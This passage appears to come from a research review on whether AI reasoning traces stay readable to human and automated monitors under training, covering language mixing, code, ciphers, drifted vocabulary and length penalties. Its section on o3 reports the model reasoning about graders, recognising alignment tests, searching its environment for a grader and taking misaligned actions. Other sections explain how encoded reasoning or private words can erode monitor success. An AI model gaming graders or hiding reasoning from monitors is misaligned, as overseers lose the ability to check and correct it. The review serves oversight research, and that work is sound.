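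One workable test is whether a competent reader can say in plain words what a passage asserts and reach the same next step from it. The reader may use ordinary help, such as a translator, a programmer, or a definition given earlier in the trace. If no competent reader can do this even with such help, the passage is unreadable.

### One inference written six ways

Suppose a box contains only red and blue balls, with at least three times as many red as blue, and at most 24 in all. Then at most six are blue, so any seven balls must include a red one.

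The verdicts below are predictions. They assume that perplexity is measured with a base model trained on English, Chinese and code, and that the detector labels each line with a language.

| Style | The inference | Perplexity | Language detector | Restatement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | "Red is at least three times blue and there are at most 24 balls, so at most six are blue." | Low | English | Passes |
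| Algebra | r ≥ 3b, r + b ≤ 24 ⇒ 4b ≤ 24 ⇒ b ≤ 6 | Low | Unknown | Passes |
| Python | `max(b for b in range(25) for r in range(25) if r >= 3*b and r+b <= 24)` | Low | English or unknown | Passes with a programmer |
| Chinese | 红球至少是蓝球的三倍，总共最多24个，所以蓝球最多6个。 | Low | Chinese | Passes with a translator |
| Clipped notes | "red min 3x blue, 24 max, so blue max 6" | Raised | English or unknown | Passes |
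| Drifted vocabulary | "Red overshadows blue by three, the vantage is 24, so blue disclaims six." | High | English | Fails without a key |

The clipped notes score closest to the drifted sentence on perplexity because both are unusual text, although almost anyone can read the notes. The Chinese version would also have high perplexity if the base model had seen little Chinese, but that score would reflect the base model more than the trace.

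The language detector does worse, because it flags the Chinese sentence, which a translator can restate exactly, and labels the drifted one as English. The "unknown" label follows *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), in which Wang, Lange and colleagues ran a detector on each line of a trace and used that label whenever the detector's confidence fell below 0.5. Those lines usually mixed several languages or consisted mostly of symbols.

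A reader can guess at the drifted sentence's meaning because its numbers and grammar are intact. But "disclaims six" might mean that exactly, at most, or at least six are blue, and if it means at least six, the next step doesn't follow. If "disclaims" had been defined earlier in the trace as "is at most", and the other two terms had also been defined, a reader could recover the sentence's meaning as well as the algebra's.

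The test can mislead because a capable reader may ignore the passage and solve the puzzle independently. A tester can check for this by planting a mistake in the plain English version. If it ends with the false conclusion "so at most eight are blue", a reader who is using it will report eight. Translation can also lose a detail, and comparing the next step catches the loss only if that step needed the detail.

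A particular model may struggle to use a reasoning trace even when translation can recover its meaning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models given traces in Swahili or Telugu usually answered more accurately when researchers first translated the traces into English.

### The foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex

Apollo Research measured the script figures for GPT-5.3-Codex (0.55% of reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2) in tests of a near-final version. OpenAI reported them in the model's system card, which describes its safety testing.

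Apollo found that a foreign word often made sense in its English sentence. A translator could restore such a sentence, so it would pass the restatement test, but "often" leaves open how many of the substitutions made no sense. Foreign words were more common in repetitive loops, and translating a loop just produces the same loop in English, with no next step for the reader to reach. A burst of foreign script may therefore be more useful as a warning that the reasoning has broken down than as a measure of how much an English reader is missing. The percentage also misses French or Spanish words, since they use the Latin alphabet.

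*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar patterns in QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model trained partly on outcomes. When the model was given competition mathematics problems in Chinese, 77.4% of its responses switched between Chinese and English. Most often it borrowed a single phrase. In one Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, it used the English word "undefined", which takes one token, while either Chinese equivalent takes two. This is mild compression, and a bilingual reader can still understand everything. At other times the model got stuck, switched entirely to English, and often still failed to solve the problem, which resembles what Apollo saw.

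In the same research, R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and none of the English ones. Its successor R1, which had been rewarded for keeping to one language, switched on 27.1% of the Chinese problems. DeepSeek had reported more language mixing in R1-Zero than in R1. Li and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may come from their test settings, under which the model always wrote its most likely next token. If so, R1-Zero's mixing came largely from less likely tokens chosen by random sampling.

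### What it costs to reason in another language

If a model loses a lot of accuracy when it leaves a familiar language, outcome-based training should discourage it from leaving. Measurements on models not trained to reason in the requested language made the loss look large. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) began each trace with a sentence in the requested language saying that the model would think in that language. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, this raised the share of AIME traces in the requested language from 46% to 98% but lowered accuracy from 26% to 17%. Accuracy on grade-school problems rose slightly.

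Training a model to reason in a language other than English removes much of the accuracy loss. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, fine-tuned pairs of 8-billion-parameter models on the same questions and answers. One model in each pair learned from reasoning traces in French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili, and the other from traces in English. Each model trained on about 10 billion tokens. Reasoning in a language other than English lowered average accuracy by 1.9 to 3.5 points. On AIME problems, the loss was five to seven points for most of the languages and 12 for Swahili.

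Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) rewarded correct answers and added a bonus if the trace was also in a chosen language. Models trained to reason in English did better than models trained to reason in the language of the question, but only by 1.3 to 4.1 points on average. The gap was wider for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French or Chinese. It may narrow as models improve. *DeepSEA* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of Southeast Asian languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy depended less on the language it reasoned in than the other models' accuracy did.

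So the accuracy lost by switching from English to another major language, which the pretraining view partly relies on, is only a few points once a model has been trained in that language. Even a few points can steer training, though. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes rewarding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for solving word problems posed in Ukrainian. Ukrainian words fell from 83% of its output to 0.3%, replaced by English, and accuracy rose from 54% to 71%. Most of the switch happened within about 150 training steps.

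Harder problems made such switches more likely. A small Qwen model trained on easy problems in Korean still wrote 86.5% Korean words when tested on competition mathematics. When the researchers mixed harder problems into its training, the figure dropped to 2.1%, and accuracy rose from 27% to 47%. (Some of that gain probably came from practising on harder problems, whatever the language.)

1a3orn and Roger could see both results as support for their view, because training pulled the traces towards the language that the models knew best. But it also pulled them away from the language of the questions, which made them harder to follow for a reader of Ukrainian or Korean. That fits Schoen's point that training will change a model's wording unless something prevents it. It also fits the view that the outcome depends on the details. A reward for staying in Ukrainian almost completely prevented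 the switch but reduced accuracy modestly, and Dobler and colleagues applied their bonus for non-English reasoning only where at least 2.5% of a model's starting traces already used the language.

It is less clear whether mixing languages helps a model beyond letting it use its stronger language. Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words on Chinese problems, and its accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 5.6 points. But the same restriction improved its answers to fill-in questions from China's college entrance examination. Wang and colleagues restricted the scripts that models could use on logic puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Reasoning in Latin letters or in Chinese characters helped a lot, but allowing both was no better than allowing one. By contrast, *ExpLang* (2026) reports larger gains, with fewer reasoning tokens, when a model could choose its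 reasoning language during reinforcement learning than when it was kept to English. If mixing does help, outcome-based training could produce more of it, and monitors would need to read several languages but not break a code.

### Reasoning in code

Programming languages differ from English prose much more than French does, but models have seen a great deal of code in pretraining. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave six models 40 kinds of algorithmic task. The models averaged 17.21% accuracy when they reasoned in prose and 17.37% when they wrote Python and then worked through it themselves. When a computer ran the same Python, accuracy rose to 48.84%. Writing code instead of prose therefore didn't reduce the models' accuracy, and almost all the improvement came from having a computer execute the code.

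Tong and colleagues also ran a kind of restatement test, in which they had a model turn the code back into prose, then gave that prose to a model with the original question. The prose helped about as much as reasoning written in prose from the start. The translator was matched to the model that wrote the code, so the result doesn't rule out a private style that only related models understand, though there is little room for such a style in Python.

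A model can also solve more problems when it replaces most of its prose with code. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a short plan in English and then do the rest of its reasoning in Python, reading the output of each piece of code before writing the next. It averaged 78.1% on five sets of competition problems. The original model scored 65.0% with prose, and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored 75.2%.

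Fine-tuning on 12,200 worked examples taught the model the format but lowered its accuracy to 48.1%, and outcome-based training then added 30 points. Without the examples, reinforcement learning would have had to get the model through that initial drop in accuracy, the obstacle Roger describes for any new way of writing. Code of this kind is easy to restate and even to check, but it may reveal less than prose about why the model chose a calculation. A monitor looking for bad intentions needs that information.

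### Unfamiliar codes and private words

Models do much worse in programming languages that are rare in their training data. *EsoLang-Bench* tests them on five deliberately awkward languages, which it estimates have 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data than Python. Leading models that solved 85–95% of standard programming problems solved at most 11% in these languages. The benchmark tests whether models can write programs in a language, which isn't quite the same as reasoning in it.

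Models can fail to reason in even a simple cipher if they haven't been trained to use it. ROT-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so "blue" becomes "oyhr". Anyone who recognises it can decode it quickly, so it passes the restatement test, though its perplexity would be high. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that prompting could not get open models to reason coherently in ROT-13, but that a 70-billion-parameter model could do so after fine-tuning and usually got its intermediate steps right.

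A more radical experiment suggests that practice can make up for a vocabulary's lack of human meaning. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes teaching a model to reason in a new vocabulary of abstract tokens. The model scored 87.4 on the MATH-500 problems, and 90.6 after reinforcement learning. Shuffling the tokens in its traces lowered the first score by 4.2 points and the second by 7.8, so reinforcement learning made the answers depend more on token order. A translator or programmer would have no familiar language or code to start from when reading such a trace. The result weakens the claim that a model would gain little by leaving human language, since this one reasoned well without it. It does not weaken the separate claim that ordinary training would struggle to produce such reasoning, because the researchers supplied the vocabulary and taught the model to use it.

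Drifted vocabulary is a different problem, because its words look familiar and a key might translate them if each word keeps a stable meaning. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) tests models on prompts in which words are swapped, either by a reversible rule or in a way that cannot be undone. Models did slightly better with the reversible swaps across four datasets and six models, which suggests that they can partly work out a consistent code from context.

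Schoen roughly estimates that terms like "illusions" make good sense about a third of the time in o3's traces, which suggests that they don't have fixed meanings a reader could learn in the same way. Passages like these support the prediction of drift much more strongly than Chinese characters or Python do.

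## What happens to readability over the course of training

A strange word in a finished model's trace could have come from reinforcement learning, from mid-training, or from the safety training that often follows. Researchers can't tell which by comparing finished models, as *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* does. They need to run the same tests on checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at intervals during training. Very few have measured readability directly this way. Most have tracked something close to it, such as how well a monitor can predict the model's behaviour or how often the model uses certain words.

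### OpenAI's two large runs

Guan and colleagues ran OpenAI's monitorability tests on checkpoints from two frontier training runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a marked fall in the middle of the Codex Max run. Longer reasoning traces were also easier to monitor.

The early rise happens even though the reward doesn't depend on whether a monitor can use the trace. One plausible reason is that a model learning to work through problems writes down more of its reasoning, which gives the monitor more information.

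Monitorability on the sandbagging test appeared to fall late in training, contrary to the overall pattern, but this was the false alarm described earlier.

The fall in the middle of the Codex Max run is harder to interpret, because developers often change other settings during a run. At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, for example, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy and response length both jumped as a result. If monitorability depends on length, a change like this would affect it too, regardless of any change in wording. Two runs are also too few to show whether such a dip is common, as Guan and colleagues caution.

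### New words in o3, and familiar words with new referents

An appendix to the 2025 study of o3 by Apollo Research and OpenAI examines unusual terminology during part of the model's capabilities training, which is reinforcement learning meant to make the model better at tasks, before any safety training. Terms that o3 had hardly used at the start became much more common. The figure of 60,000 times for "overshadow" comes from comparing the frequency of these terms with web text from around 2017.

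A co-author later repeated the count for "autop", which o3 uses for various things related to automated testing, as in "autop-run", and found that its frequency also rose from almost nothing. The co-author's best guess is that the word comes from AutoPrompt, a prompt-generation method published in 2020. The odd terms were more frequent on GPQA's science questions than in alignment tests, so they aren't just a way of talking about being tested.

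OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines what some of o3's words referred to at different checkpoints. Metagaming here means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story a test presents. For example, one test checks whether the model will falsify a log when it has to record values that exceed a required limit. A model that starts to wonder how someone will score its log is metagaming.

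Across five tests of this kind, o3 rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early in training. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of those uses referred to something outside the story, such as a grader or a monitor.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these terms, whereas a phrase like "disclaim disclaim illusions" is obvious at a glance. For example, if the fictional company has a program that collects its readings, the trace might contain the sentence "The aggregator will flag anything over 80." This is good English, and a word count would show nothing strange, because an aggregator belongs in the story. A reader has to tell from the surrounding text whether the model means the company's software, in which case it is doing its job, or the program that will grade it, in which case it may be working out what it can get away with.

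Two changes could make a word like "watchers" more common. The model may think about graders more often, or it may start to use "watchers" as its name for them. With invented numbers:

| | Passages about graders | Passages that call them "watchers" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Later, if only the topic changes | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Later, if only the name changes | 100 | 50 | 50% |

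The word becomes ten times as common in both cases, but only the last row is semantic drift.

There is good evidence that o3 reasoned more about oversight and reward ("metagaming") as training progressed, in both alignment tests and engineering tests. On the alignment tests, the share of traces in which it recognised that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also began searching its working environment for a grader. Longer traces don't explain the increase in metagaming, because in the log test it rose steadily while the traces stayed about the same length.

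The evidence that names changed is weaker. One of the four terms in the analysis is "reward", which a model can use for a grader's score without giving the word a new meaning. "Watchers" and "aggregator" are better candidates for drift because English has more common names for a grader. Counting which name the model used each time it mentioned a grader would separate the two changes.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that some of these traces were hard to interpret even after careful reading. They could not tell directly from the trace why the model had taken certain misaligned actions. Even apparently simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in training, were hard to answer because the model used terms like "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably.

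All of this happened before the safety training that seems to have made o3's repetitive loops more common. nostalgebraist accepts that the earlier traces lack the loops but still finds those traces much less readable than any other developer's. So o3's vocabulary changed during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, as expected on Schoen's view, but this doesn't show that the same would happen with a different starting model.

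### How a monitor can keep up while the wording changes

o3's monitorability mostly held, yet its vocabulary changed. Both can be true, because a monitor may need to understand only one clear statement in a long trace.

Suppose a trace mentions the relevant fact $n$ times, and each mention has a probability $q$ of being in words that the monitor can't follow. If the mentions are independent, the monitor will understand at least one of them with probability

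$$1-q^n.$$

| Share of mentions the monitor can't follow | Success with 10 mentions | Success with 20 mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 89% | 99% |
| 90% | 65% | 88% |
| 95% | 40% | 64% |

With ten mentions, half could become unreadable with almost no effect on the monitor's success, but it would fall quickly after that. Longer traces can also hide a loss of readability. If a model goes from ten mentions, 20% of them readable, to twenty mentions, 10% of them readable, the monitor's success barely changes (89% to 88%). Monitorability tracked trace length in OpenAI's runs, so the curve could stay flat there even as sentences became harder to read.

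The independence assumption favors the monitor. A model that adopts a private word for something will probably use it every time, so ten mentions may help the monitor no more than one. Drift in a single important word could therefore do harm well before the table suggests, although the monitor might work out the word's meaning from context.

### When gibberish earns a reward

Meta's *CWM* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter open model for programming, and the commenter on o3 cites it as evidence that drift also happens in an unrelated family of models. Gibberish became rarer early in reinforcement learning because attempts that contained it tended to fail. Later it could increase again, especially on long software-engineering tasks, when a few attempts containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them.

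Reasoning can become less readable because outcome-based training reinforces every token of a successful attempt equally. On software tasks, an attempt could include up to 131,000 tokens and 128 rounds of writing and running commands. If the model wrote a paragraph of nonsense in the third round and fixed the bug in the fortieth, training would reinforce the nonsense as strongly as the fix.

Over many attempts, training should still discourage gibberish that makes failure more likely. But when few attempts succeed, training can reinforce gibberish that happens to appear in them. Once the model writes that gibberish more often, more of its successes will contain it.

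Meta stopped the increase with a filter that discarded any attempt containing a token that was both rare in the vocabulary and very unlikely at that point in the text, with a probability below about one in 950,000. (Picking tokens at random from the vocabulary would give each one a probability of one in 128,256.) This is a form of trace supervision, so we can't tell from the finished model's traces what outcome rewards alone would have produced. The filter would also miss a word like "watchers", which is fairly common and no longer unlikely once the model has adopted it.

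*CWM* gives no curve or rate for the gibberish, so it shows that training can reinforce nonsense but not how much. nostalgebraist accepts it as some evidence of this but doubts that it explains why some frontier models are more readable than others. Meta trained the model without a divergence penalty, but it devoted a third of the final run's data to repeating supervised examples, which should have helped keep the model's language stable, and it also used the filter.

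Language mixing can also grow during training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports in its appendix that a model trained without a language reward kept less and less to the target language as training went on. *Think Natively* (2025) reports a more extreme result for a multilingual model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the reward for staying in the language of the question made the model more accurate, but it then answered every question in English.

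A change in vocabulary can also be harmless. At one point in training, R1-Zero suddenly began using "wait" much more often when rechecking its work. Word frequencies would show a large shift, but if anything the word makes a trace easier to follow, because it marks where the model revises its reasoning.

### What small models show

Because smaller models take less compute to train, researchers can vary the training and see what changes. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* describes training two open reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, for 800 steps on different kinds of data. The researchers mostly tested whether a monitor could tell from the trace when a hint had changed the answer. The table gives the average change in the monitorability score, which runs from 0 to 1.

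| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat overstated, because each is the best result from several noisy checkpoints. Even so, the pattern resembles OpenAI's, with a quick improvement followed by little change. The differences between rows suggest that the outcome depends on the details of training. In the 4-billion-parameter model, training on science alone considerably reduced monitorability on the code and sandbagging tests.

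The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. After 400 steps of training on mathematics, the smaller model scored 0.39 when trained on easy problems and 0.21 when trained on hard ones. The researchers suggest that it succeeded too rarely on the hard problems to develop consistent habits of reasoning.

Allowing longer responses during training lowered the score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that longer traces are easier to monitor, but a small model may use the extra tokens for repetition rather than useful reasoning.

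The gains themselves are also open to doubt. Monitorability rose most in models whose answers drew more on the prompt, as measured by attention weights, and tended to be lower when answers drew more on the trace. Because the test changes the prompt, a model could score well even if its trace had little effect on its answer.

Yu and colleagues tested that effect directly by cutting traces short. Between the start and end of training, the causal importance of the trace fell on 19 of their 40 puzzle tasks. On 18 tasks it ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was practically fixed before it began to write. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. With smaller improvements, both tended to fall substantially.

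On a geometry task, for instance, the traces began to include the equations of lines and the point where they crossed. On a task about rearranging matrices, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate results. The model tended to do better on both measures on tasks where its traces grew longer, as in OpenAI's runs. But these results mostly concern reasoning that the model stopped writing down rather than unclear wording.

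The same problem affects the finding that reasoning gets worse as accuracy improves. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. Accuracy rose while the share of correct reasoning traces fell. The traces first grew longer, then shortened as accuracy levelled off. By the end, the models did about as well with their reasoning turned off.

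However, this is weak evidence about readability. A trace counted as correct only if it contained no false statements and skipped no steps, so a model that had learned to do a step internally would fail for leaving it out, even if everything it wrote was true and easy to read. Training was also very short. Singh and colleagues ran 100 iterations and took measurements every 50 steps, which would give only three points on a curve. They also include OpenAI models whose weights are not public, but don't explain how they trained them.

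### The most direct test

Sullivan and Koller come closest to measuring readability itself. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using reinforcement learning for some copies and supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions for others. They cut each trace off at ten points, starting before its first word, and asked three other small models to guess the answer it was leading to from the trace alone, without the question.

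| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Readability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The gap is the area between the readers' two success curves, and a negative number means the reinforcement-learning traces were harder to follow. Accuracy before training includes right answers even when the model went on to write another question instead of stopping.

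Sullivan and Koller think drift arises when a task is new to the model. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its measured gain came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve them. The gap remained for those two models when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints of similar accuracy.

Some of Llama's traces show this drift. In one problem, a person has two fewer jewels than someone with 25. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and gave the correct answer. In another, a groomer charges $100, and the model called this the cost of the dog before arriving at the right price for the grooming. The model used familiar words and symbols in ways that no longer matched their usual meaning, but it still got the reward.

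But the comparison is with fine-tuned copies, not with the models before training. The copies had learned from tidy worked solutions, so they may have become more readable while the models trained with reinforcement learning stayed the same. A weak base model might well write "2 - 25 = 23" without any reinforcement learning. Three models are also too few to establish that novelty causes drift, since Qwen differs from the other two in pretraining as well as initial accuracy.

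Sullivan and Koller also prove that outcome rewards place no limit on how far traces can drift from human language. They treat a training run as a sequence of checkpoints whose average reward never falls. They then construct a run that drifts arbitrarily far, by mixing the starting model with one that always writes the least human-like trace possible and then the best answer. A rising reward curve therefore can't guarantee readable traces, though they acknowledge that real training wouldn't necessarily take such a path. They also prove that drift is limited when a model is fine-tuned on a fixed set of examples.

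### How much training the evidence covers

A rough count of arithmetic operations shows the scale of training these results cover. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. R1-Zero made 512 attempts in each of 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million in all. With 37 billion active parameters and an assumed average of 5,000 tokens per attempt, the total is about $10^{22}$ operations. The figure for CWM uses its maximum batch sizes up to step 16,500 and leaves out the repeated supervised examples.

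| Training run | Approximate operations | What researchers reported about the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Koller, each run | at most about 10¹⁹ | Whether other models could follow them |
| Singh and colleagues, each run | under 10²⁰ | Length and correctness |
| R1-Zero | 10²² | Poor readability and mixed languages, without a curve |
| CWM | 3 × 10²² | A fall and then a rise in gibberish, without a curve |

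The only direct measurement of readability comes from the smallest training runs, and it compares selected checkpoints instead of following one model step by step. OpenAI's evidence comes from frontier models, but it concerns monitorability and word use rather than readability itself.

Current runs are much larger than the open ones in the table. If each of the processors that Reflection used for Beam's reinforcement learning performed $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, the four-week run took about $10^{25}$ operations. The forum estimates of how much reinforcement learning it would take to teach a model a new language start at $10^{27}$ operations, more than 30,000 times CWM's total. The open runs are too small to test those estimates. Their results are more relevant to drift in individual words, which appeared in o3 without any new language.

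In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to vary pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and tested 36 combinations of the two stages. The models reasoned in chess moves instead of words, so the experiment did not measure readability. But it weakens the argument that training can only reinforce what a model already does fairly often, because on hard puzzles reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before. The training also strengthened some wrong moves.

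The other result is that the best share of a computing budget to spend on reinforcement learning grew as the total budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. If language models behave similarly, developers will have good reason to extend the stage of training that least directly requires the trace to be readable.

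## What length penalties do to the wording of reasoning

Developers have practical reasons to shorten reasoning traces. Each token takes computing time, users wait while the model writes, and a long trace can fill the model's whole context. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on one of DeepSeek's later models, the company tightened the limits on the model's traces to reduce cost and delay. The model still tended to check its own work repeatedly when using software tools, and on some tasks it often exceeded its 128,000-token limit.

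Rewarding only right answers doesn't discourage long reasoning. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a right answer earns the same reward after 2,000 tokens as after 50. Developers therefore add a length penalty, and training then favours any cut that reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the reward for accuracy.

Suppose a trace for 17 × 24 reads "17 × 20 is 340. Let me check that. 17 × 20 is 340. And 17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408." A model could shorten this by dropping the check, which only repeats the calculation. It could drop grammatical words and write "17×20 340, 17×4 68, total 408", which most readers can still follow. It could drop a step and write "340, so the total is 408", leaving the reader to work out where the other 68 came from. It could also write the steps in a code that nobody else understands.

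Length penalties have so far mostly removed repetition and checking from models' reasoning. Strong penalties have also removed steps that readers needed, and sometimes steps that the model itself needed. Length penalties can also make a model drop grammatical words, such as "the", but the experiments don't show them producing a new language.

### Ways to reward a shorter trace

The penalty described earlier subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Other methods differ in whether dropping a single word increases the reward. In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

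Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three methods. ThinkPrune sets a hard cap. It cuts every response off at $L$ tokens and scores what remains:

$$R=c(\text{first }L\text{ tokens}).$$

A response that finishes within the length limit earns no extra reward for being shorter, so once the model's reasoning fits, training gives it no incentive to leave out grammatical words.

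L1 puts a target length $b$ in the prompt ("Think for 1,000 tokens") and penalizes any departure from it:

$$R=c-\alpha\,|b-n|.$$

With a length target, a response can also lose reward for being too short. Once the model meets the target, dropping small words helps only if the model uses the freed space for something more useful.

A group length penalty, which Moonshot used for its model Kimi k1.5, compares each response with the others that the model wrote for the same question:

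$$\ell=0.5-\frac{n-n_{\min}}{n_{\max}-n_{\min}}.$$

The shortest response in the group gets a length score $\ell$ of 0.5, and the longest gets −0.5. A right answer earns $1+w\ell$, where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

The table shows an example with four attempts and $w=1$. As in V3.2's training, the last column is each attempt's reward minus the group's average of 0.75, without dividing by the standard deviation.

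| Answer | Tokens | $\ell$ | Reward | Weight on every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.75 |
| Right | 2,000 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.25 |
| Right | 3,000 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |

The longest attempt is correct, but training makes all of its tokens less likely. If it had been the only correct attempt and the wrong ones had been shorter, its weight would have been +0.375. So training can make the same careful solution more likely on a hard problem and less likely on an easy one.

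*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes a problem with the length reward for a small language model that Vollmer built alone. The reward compared each right answer's length with the median for right answers in its group. Once more than two-thirds of a group's answers were right, it punished correct solutions for being long. Vollmer proved that this would happen and fixed it with one line of code.

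The group formula can reward small cuts in wording far more than a fixed per-token penalty does, because it depends on where a response's length falls between the shortest and the longest, however close those are. If every attempt takes between 1,000 and 1,040 tokens, a model can gain a full point at $w=1$ by dropping 40 small words. At the earlier rate of 0.0001 per token, the same cut would gain 0.004. *ERR+* (2026) describes a similar reward, which measures each response's distance from the group's average length in standard deviations.

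Other designs leave most words alone. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes a penalty that starts only when a response gets close to the cutoff. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula of this type, which it applies to long factual answers. The penalty is zero up to $L_m-L_c$ tokens, then grows steadily and reaches −1 at the maximum, $L_m$:

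$$R_{\text{length}}=\frac{(L_m-L_c)-n}{L_c}.$$

With a maximum of 10,000 and $L_c=2{,}000$, the first 8,000 tokens are free and a 9,000-token response loses half a point.

For a small coding model, *FrogNano* (2026) uses a logarithm. A successful attempt gets $N$ free tokens, and beyond that its reward is

$$R=1-\alpha\ln(n/N).$$

An extra token adds about $\alpha/n$ to the length penalty, so dropping a word from a 100,000-token attempt reduces the penalty a tenth as much as dropping one from a 10,000-token attempt. The penalty does not apply to failed attempts.

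A developer can also do without a length reward, by sampling several traces for each question and fine-tuning the model on the shortest one that reached the right answer:

$$z^*=\arg\min_{z_i:\,c_i=1}|z_i|.$$

All the candidates are traces the model already writes, so one round can't teach it a style it never uses, but repeated rounds could gradually move it further.

### How much can go before accuracy falls

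*ExpThink* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that training can remove padding. Its method cut the average trace from 218 steps to 81, where a step is a block of text between blank lines. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.3%. Words that signal hesitation or a change of direction, such as "wait" and "however", fell by 79%. Steps fell by only 63%, so the average step contained over 40% fewer of these words.

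Some of those words may have been useful to a reader. A monitor, for example, could look for a change of plan wherever the model writes "wait". *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a model can use tokens on a useful check or on an unhelpful repetition, so its method labels parts of a trace as reasoning, execution or revision and uses the labels to determine what to penalize. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) separates core tokens from redundant ones. Both methods are designed around accuracy and length, so they may remove a sentence that a reader needs if the model can reach the answer without it.

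There is also a theoretical reason to expect that some cuts cost nothing. In Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, a reasoning trace is a series of choices that together pick one answer out of $N$. With $k$ steps, each a choice among $m$ options, an upper limit on the error is proportional to

$$k\,m^{2/d},\qquad m^k=N,$$

where $d$ measures how many independent ways the inputs vary. For a million possible answers and $d=3$, the expression equals 10,000 for a single step, about 65 for three steps, 25 for nine and 32 for twenty. Cutting twenty steps to nine lowers the limit, while cutting nine to three more than doubles it. The steps in this model are abstract choices, so the result can't say which sentences to delete.

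*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) shows the effect of an excessive length penalty on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on grade-school mathematics. The penalty was 0.005 per token, so 200 tokens were penalized as heavily as a wrong answer. The last column below applies that penalty to the reported averages.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Accuracy minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.15 |
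| 30 steps | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.18 |
| 50 steps | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.21 |

Training successfully increased the total reward, but the model got worse at mathematics. These traces averaged only 78 tokens at the start, so they had little padding to remove. The model almost certainly dropped steps it needed.

Longer traces can lose far more before accuracy suffers, but this depends on the problem. Vollmer's report gives the accuracy and median length for Logos, the larger of two models, with and without reinforcement learning:

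| Test | No reinforcement learning | After 198 steps | After 264 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60.0%, 23,400 tokens | 40.0%, 3,713 tokens | 33.3%, 2,224 tokens |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.0%, 13,857 tokens | 43.4%, 2,687 tokens | 35.9%, 978 tokens |
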